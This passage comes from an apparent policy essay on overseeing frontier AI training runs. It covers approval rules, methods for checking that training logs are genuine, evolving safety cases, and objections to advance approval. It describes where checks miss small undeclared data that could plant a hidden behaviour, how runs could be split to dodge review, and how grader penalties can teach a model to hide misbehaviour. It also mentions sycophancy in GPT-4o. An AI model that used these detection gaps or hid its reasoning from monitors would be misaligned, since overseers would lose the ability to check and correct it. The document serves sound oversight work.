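If each approval took a week and the processors sat idle meanwhile, the delays would be 12 weeks, five weeks and one week. Most of the training took place over one summer, so a 12-week delay might have nearly doubled the length of the run. For comparison, OpenAI's September stop lasted 11 days.

The actual delay would be shorter if the team could keep training while it waited for approval. It could have continued the second cooldown on the existing mixture until someone approved the Python code, and requested approval for the shuffle and the mathematics data together. But around step 80,000 the run was failing, and the team tried two unsuccessful repairs before finding one that worked. Waiting for separate approval of each repair would have meant three weeks without useful training, for changes that had nothing to do with safety.

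Under the loosest rule, only the restarted cooldown needs approval. Together with the discarded cooldown, it brought the total to about 7.5 trillion tokens, and it makes sense for a reviewer to hear about that.

The count makes limits look better than they should, though, because it is easy to choose good ones after reading the log. If the plan had also included a fixed list of permitted datasets, the replacement mathematics data and the Python code might both have needed approval. If it had banned changes to the attention mechanism, QK-Norm would have needed approval too. Limits written before the run might have led to three or four approvals.

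No approval rule would have caught the run's two worst accidents, the disabled update filter and the leaked test questions, because staff would not have requested approval for something they did not intend. The leak broke one of the invented limits. Under any of the rules, the reviewer would have had to rely on records, searches and a duty to report breaches to learn of either accident.

Marin's run also had no post-training, the stage where frontier developers change things most often. If a laboratory repaired 100 RL environments in a month and each approval took a week, one after another, the approvals would take almost two years. Even a rule that required approval only for changes to named elements would be unworkable if "RL environments" were on the list. Declared limits look like the only rule that could work for post-training.

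### Checking that the declared training took place

A reviewer who approves limits needs a way to check afterwards whether the developer kept to them. The reviewer can start with logs, but a developer could fabricate them or omit jobs that exceeded the limits.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes three main checks a reviewer can use to test whether a training log is genuine. The developer first hands over the training data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals.

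The most direct one is to repeat a piece of the training. The reviewer loads a checkpoint, trains on the data that the developer says came next, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Two honest repetitions differ slightly because of hardware noise, so the reviewer calculates

error = (distance between the repeated and the reported end point) ÷ (average distance that the two moved from the start)

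Suppose the weights moved 10 units during the segment. If rerunning the segment ends 0.2 units from the reported weights, the error is 2% of that movement, which may be ordinary noise. If it ends 3 units away, the error is 30%, and the developer probably did something it didn't declare.

Repeating training takes a lot of compute, so the reviewer uses a check that needs less on all the other segments. A model predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a given passage, memorisation is the average loss on unseen text minus the loss on the passage. If unseen text has a loss of 2.40 and the passage has 2.30, memorisation is 0.10. Memorisation should jump at the checkpoint after the segment that contained the passage. If the developer made up a checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the jump will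 be missing or too small. Checking 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% of the original training compute.

The remaining check stops a developer from searching for innocent-looking data that would lead to the weights it already has. The developer has to derive both the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A developer who swaps one document gets a different order, which no longer matches the checkpoints.

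Choi and colleagues tested their checks mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and on open models with up to one billion. The checks caught transcripts that combined two different runs, and checkpoints that somebody had calculated instead of trained. The memorisation check missed undeclared data when the researchers added 50% more text of the same type to one segment, or 5% of a different type. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, so a reviewer would have known to repeat the training there.

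That is encouraging for large breaches, but much less so for small ones. Choi and colleagues say the method can't detect a modest amount of data added in a few segments, which might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. Memorisation also seems weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is falling. Mid-training usually happens then, often on the data a reviewer would most like to check.

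The method doesn't work for RL, where the model generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order beforehand. For now, a reviewer of an RL run has to rely on records of what the model did and how the graders scored it, such as the transcripts that OpenAI wants developers to keep in write-once storage.

A reviewer can still check a run that changes partway. If new data arrives, the developer can compute a new hash for each batch and continue, provided each batch is large. Marin could have done this before adding its Python code at step 174,000. But the method proves only how one set of weights was produced. Marin's discarded cooldown is not part of the final model's history, so the final model could pass every check without the reviewer learning about the cooldown. To check a compute ceiling, a reviewer therefore needs records for the whole data centre.

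### Later work on the same problem

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that researchers rarely know the final training procedure until they have tried to train. If they commit early, they may choose a procedure that doesn't work or write a commitment too vague to guarantee anything. SciCheck lets researchers experiment freely within a few fixed constraints, such as the permitted dataset. Before each run they want verified, they post a blueprint with all the settings to a record that nobody can alter. A rejected or failed attempt stays on the record, and the researchers post a new blueprint for the next one.

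During the run, the researchers commit to their checkpoints at regular intervals. The verifier then picks random segments to repeat, so the researchers can't know which ones will be checked until they have committed. If a fraction s of the segments is fake and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. If 10% of segments are fake, ten checks catch the fraud 65% of the time and 29 checks 95% of the time. If only one segment in 192 is fake, ten checks catch it about 5% of the time. Random checks therefore work well against widespread fraud but can easily miss a single hidden breach.

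Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect dishonest runs from statistics alone, without repeating any training. This failed against fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics, because they looked no more unusual than honest runs. The networks had at most 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training, mostly because the verifier also trained a reference model, which would be impractical for a frontier run. The random checks themselves took little computation and provided most of the verification, so they are the more promising part.

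*OVIG* (2026) also reruns randomly chosen intervals of training and compares the results with checkpoints that the trainer has committed to. It needs the whole training path to be fixed before the run starts, so that both sides can work out the order of the data independently. That would suit a run that follows its plan exactly, but Marin's run would have needed a new declaration after nearly every change.

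Proposals for arms-control-style agreements go further because they are designed for two sides that distrust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, which could verify practically all properties of a run without revealing the developer's secrets to a rival. It also suggests having individual chips occasionally save a signed snapshot of the weights they hold, which would give the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from the developer's own log.

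*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds plausibility constraints that would be hard to meet with a false history. For example, the performance of successive checkpoints should follow a scaling law, and any model that a company uses at large scale should have a declared training history. The scaling-law constraint would need some tolerance, because honestly reported runs also have spikes, changes of data and sudden drops in loss.

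All these methods require the verifier to have the developer's data, weights and code, and hardware that can reproduce the training. These requirements are easy to overlook in small experiments, but for a frontier model the verifier would probably have to work inside the developer's own data centre.

### Safety cases that change with the facts

Commitments and checks are of little use unless someone has explained, in a safety case, why they make the run safe enough. The safety case needs updating because some of the facts it relies on will change.

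Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which includes the conditions under which the argument holds. In their sketch for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the developer allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the pretraining compute. Beyond either margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

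This is a declared limit with a built-in expiry, and it would be easy to apply. A developer could do up to 10²⁵ operations of extra training on that model before it needed a new case. But compute is a poor measure of changes in behaviour. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably used far less than 10% of the model's pretraining compute, so it wouldn't have triggered a new case.

The 10% margin should therefore be one of several triggers. A safety case for RL might assume that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that the model's written reasoning reveals its intentions, and that no environment rewards breaking out. For each assumption, it would list an observation that would undermine it and a person who has to act. For instance, if tests showed the model reasoning less openly than before, the second assumption would fail and the run would stop, however little compute the developer had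 used.

The objective in the same sketch is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand or more people below one in ten million. Testing alone can't show this, because 95% confidence in a rate that low would take about 30 million years of accident-free experience. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from the argument, so errors in the argument matter more than the number of tests passed.

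Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that current AI safety cases have lost the most important part of the safety case idea. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system is retired. They argue that most work on frontier AI instead builds the case around the decision to release, and so treats a model as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment." Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and tests such as throwing dead birds into them are only one part of the safety case.

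This criticism fits the record of 2025 and 2026 well. Training caused both GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's early willingness to obey harmful instructions, and tests before release caught only the Claude problem. Feakins and colleagues also recommend a hazard log, a running list of possible sources of harm and the action each one needs. OpenAI's testers could have recorded their unease about GPT-4o in such a log, even without a measurement to support it.

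They also object to splitting a safety case by stage, as some researchers propose for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the three-part test by treating the approvals before, during and after the run as three separate files. It is safer to keep one case with several decision dates, so that the reviewer can revisit a conclusion about pretraining after a change in RL. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 address part of the criticism because they require a case during training, but they cover only RL and leave out the stages before and after it.

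Feakins and colleagues specialize in safety assurance, but their paper doesn't show that their approach works for AI. Their example is a basic diagram about weapons knowledge and deceptive models, and they admit that many of the quantitative methods used in other industries may not carry over. Even for those industries, Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases reduce accidents, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

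### Objections to approving commitments in advance

Rules like these can be too vague to bind anyone. OpenAI writes that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment", and Pachocki's condition for passing a loss limit, a "certain concrete milestone" in monitoring, is not yet concrete. Under the visibility condition, a reviewer should refuse any commitment on which two people with the same records could disagree, which removes the worst cases. Where judgement is unavoidable, the plan can name who decides and by when, and say that the run stops if they miss the deadline. EcoHealth's growth limit had a number but no agreed way to measure it. A rule that paused the work until NIH ruled on the mouse result would have prevented much of the dispute that followed.

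Developers could also split a run to escape review. If each extension of a model may use up to 10% of the compute behind it so far, a developer could add 9% every month and nearly triple the total in a year without review. An easy fix is to count all compute added since the last approved safety case, so that the second 9% already exceeds the limit. The count has to carry over with the weights, including those from merged branches and from base models taken from another company. A declared history for every model in large-scale use would help, though it wouldn't settle how to count a larger model that wrote some of the training text.

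The objection that reviewers lack time and access is the strongest of the four. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review safety cases as an unsolved problem for developers and regulators. Approving limits instead of changes greatly reduces the work, as the Marin example suggests, so reviewers can concentrate on the few decisions during the run. But they would still need access to training data, weights and logs. Marin publishes these, so anyone can check its account. A frontier company would have to give reviewers access, as OpenAI has begun to do with its four outside assessors. Without it, most of the "yes" entries in the visibility column would become "no".

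A rigid plan could block safety repairs such as OpenAI's changes to its graders, network and monitoring in August 2026. The simplest answer is to let developers tighten a plan without permission and require approval only to loosen it. They could immediately stop a run, roll it back, narrow the model's access or add monitoring, and report the change within a day. Monitoring should not count towards the compute ceiling, or developers would have a reason to skimp on it.

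Repairs to graders don't fit this rule neatly, because a penalty for getting caught looks like a tightening but can teach the model to hide the behaviour. Developers should be able to make such repairs immediately, but should have to keep the old grader and a checkpoint from before the change so that a reviewer can later compare the model before and after the repair.
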